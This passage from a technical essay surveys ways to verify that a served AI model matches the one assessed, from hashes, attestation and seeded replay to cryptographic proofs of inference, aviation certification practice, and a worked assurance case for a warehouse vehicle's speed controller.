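A provider can offer stronger evidence. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file that in practice changes whenever the file does. If an assessor records the hash of the model's weights, anyone with access to the weights file can later check whether it has changed. The hash does not show that a server loaded the file or used it to answer a particular request.

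Hardware attestation covers the first of these points and part of the second. The provider runs the model in a protected area of the chip, and the chip signs a statement of which software and weights it loaded. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one GPU by about 15% with one request at a time and by 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how commercial services run. Attestation relies on the chip maker's keys and firmware. It also identifies the software without showing that it is correct, so servers with Anthropic's compiler bug would have produced valid attestations.

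Someone who holds the weights can also run the request again and compare the results. The results usually don't match exactly, because rounding depends on how the server groups its requests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs. Software that always does the arithmetic in the same order removes this variation, but only if both runs use the same model, software and type of chip.

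Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how large the disagreement is. Many serving programs choose a token by adding pseudo-random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. An auditor who knows the random seed can reproduce the noise. Suppose the totals are 5.4 for "dog" and 5.3 for "cat", but the provider returned "cat". Rounding might explain that, but it could hardly explain a token whose total was 2.0. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs, and 300 tokens were enough to identify a model with 4-bit weights almost perfectly. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the provider and auditor used different GPUs. Checking a reply takes less time than generating it, because the auditor can process all its tokens at once.

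Providers can also publish compact fingerprints of a model's internal values with each reply. *TOPLOC* (2025), which uses 258 bytes per 32 tokens, reports detecting changes of model, prompt and precision with 100% accuracy, but Karvonen and colleagues write that its single threshold misses small deviations such as quantization. They also point out that such fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text. A provider could produce the text by other means and compute matching fingerprints afterwards.

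### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a given reply is the output of a specific function with specific weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights. Anyone can then check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the provider's hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve and suggests using such proofs to detect a routing service that substitutes a cheaper model, and perhaps to check compliance with limits on AI development.

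In principle, such a proof supplies exactly what a theorem about a model lacks. Let F be the function that the provider has committed to, and suppose someone has proved a property P for every input in a domain D:

P(x, F(x)) for every x in D

If the provider also proves that y = F(x) for a request x in D, then P(x, y) holds for the reply the user received. This requires no assumptions about the server.

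However, F is usually not the function that providers run. These proofs work with whole numbers, so researchers replace the floating-point model with an integer version. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) defines integer versions of several open models, including Qwen2.5-32B. For that model, the integer version's most probable token matched the 16-bit original's at only 86.3% of positions in a standard test. For two other models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two common benchmarks. A provider that wants to use Sable must therefore serve the integer version, and an assessor must assess that version.

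The other obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require, although it is falling quickly. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, cite an earlier system that took nearly 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Solberg proves 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Proving the tokens still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. The proofs are also large, at 106 megabytes or more.

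*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, tries to avoid the integer version. The provider runs its ordinary floating-point software, records intermediate values, and then proves that randomly chosen blocks of the computation are correct to within a rounding allowance. If half the blocks are wrong, 105 random checks all miss them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider then has a chance of at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹ of getting a false proof accepted.

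The guarantee is weaker than these numbers suggest. At Song's default settings, a provider could falsify just under half the computation in every reply and stay within the permitted limits. Stricter settings need more checks, which adds overhead. Song's full demonstrations also used small models, one with 0.6 billion parameters.

The proof systems are themselves only partly verified. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers proved its protocol sound in Lean but only tested the C++ and GPU programs that implement it.

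| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | A file is the one assessed | Whether the server uses the file | Negligible |
| Hardware attestation | A chip loaded the recorded software and weights | Whether the software is correct; trust in the chip maker | 3% to 15% of throughput in one test |
| Deterministic replay | A reply is exactly what the recorded setup produces | Replies that nobody replays | A second run on identical hardware and software |
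| Replay with a shared seed | A set of replies is close to what the claimed model produces | Deviations small enough to pass as rounding | Part of a second run; access to the weights |
| Proof of inference (Sable) | The integer version produced this reply | Whether the integer version has the properties assessed | 41 to 50 times the computing time |

### What certifiers require

Aviation authorities have dealt with part of this problem for years through DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. Under DO-333, a manufacturer that proves a property of source code can count the proof as evidence about the compiled program only if it also shows that compilation preserves the property. CompCert's theorem and the check of seL4's binary are evidence of that kind.

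The European Union Aviation Safety Agency similarly distinguishes the trained model from the inference model in its guidance on machine learning. The inference model is the trained model after engineers have converted and optimised it for the aircraft's hardware. The agency requires verification of both models.

In *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson say verification results should cover all the operating conditions of the intended use and relate to what matters in that use. For a driving system, they consider robustness to changes in the weather more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast. They also want limitations and assumptions clearly identified. Users of libcrux had to work these out from its build scripts. The guidance describes formal verification as "irrefutable evidence" that a model has a property,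 which is too strong for a deployed system unless the limitations appear next to the claim.

Keeping such records by hand is slow when a company updates its models every week. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a machine-readable record for each safety claim. Each record contains the property, a description, the measurement method, the result, the conditions, and the evidence, including a hash of the model. Software can then block a release if a required record is missing or its value is too low.

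Zhao also gives rules for deriving new records from old ones, and these rules need as much scrutiny as any other proof step. In one example, two models vote together, one accurate on 80% of attacked images and the other on 60%. Zhao suggests the minimum, 60%, as a conservative value for the pair. But if the two models never fail on the same image, both are right on only 40% of the images, and the system's accuracy can be well below 60% if it handles disagreements badly.

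### A fragment of an assurance case

Suppose a warehouse vehicle uses a small neural network to choose its speed, based on its current speed and the measured distance to the nearest obstacle. The part of the assurance case that relies on a proof might read as follows (the figures are invented).

**Claim.** Whenever an obstacle is within 2.00 metres, the speed controller requests at most 0.50 metres per second.

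A verifier has proved that the real-valued network's output is at most 0.42 for every measured distance from 0 to 2.10 metres and every current speed from 0 to 3 metres per second.

The deployed vehicle runs an 8-bit integer version of the network. A second proof shows that this version's output differs from the original network's by at most 0.05 metres per second on the same inputs, so the integer version requests at most 0.42 + 0.05 = 0.47 metres per second.

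The proofs extend to 2.10 metres because the measured distance may be too high. The sensor can overstate the distance by up to 0.05 metres. A reading may also be 0.01 seconds old, and the gap can shrink by up to another 0.05 metres in that time if the vehicle and obstacle approach each other at up to 5 metres per second.

**Assumptions.** The argument depends on these:

| Assumption | Evidence before service | Monitoring | Changes that void the claim |
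|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle runs the integer network that the second proof covers | Hash in the signed build record | Hash check at every start | Retraining or a new quantization |
| The software computes that network exactly and passes on its output unaltered | 100,000 recorded inputs replayed on the vehicle's computer without a mismatch | Fixed test inputs replayed every hour | A new compiler, library or processor; new code between the network and the motor |
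| The sensor overstates distances by at most 0.05 metres | Trials with the obstacles found on the site | Comparison with a second sensor | A new sensor or mounting; a new site |
| Readings are at most 0.01 seconds old, and nothing approaches faster than 5 metres per second | Timing tests under full load; the site's speed limits | Time stamps; speed measurements | More software on the same computer; faster vehicles on the site |
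| The current speed is between 0 and 3 metres per second | Tests of the speed limiter | A range check on every input | A new motor or limiter |

If a check fails, the vehicle stops. Other parts of the case address whether stopping is safe and whether 0.50 metres per second is slow enough near people.

The evidence in the second row is weaker than a proof. If the 100,000 inputs were independent samples of normal operation, the replay gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 such inputs cause a mismatch. The team could strengthen the evidence by verifying the compiled program, as the seL4 developers did.

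A change can void the claim without making the vehicle dangerous. Suppose the team switches to 4-bit weights and can prove only that the outputs differ by at most 0.12. The proven limit becomes 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, which is above 0.50. The vehicle may still never exceed 0.50, but the proof no longer shows this, so the team needs a tighter bound or a different network.

The most dangerous changes may leave every file untouched. If the company moves the vehicle to a warehouse with glass doors, the hashes still match and the replayed inputs still give the right answers. But a laser sensor can miss the doors because its beam passes through glass, and a second sensor of the same type would miss them too. Monitoring would not detect this, so someone has to notice that "a new site" is in the last column and repeat the sensor trials before the vehicle starts work.
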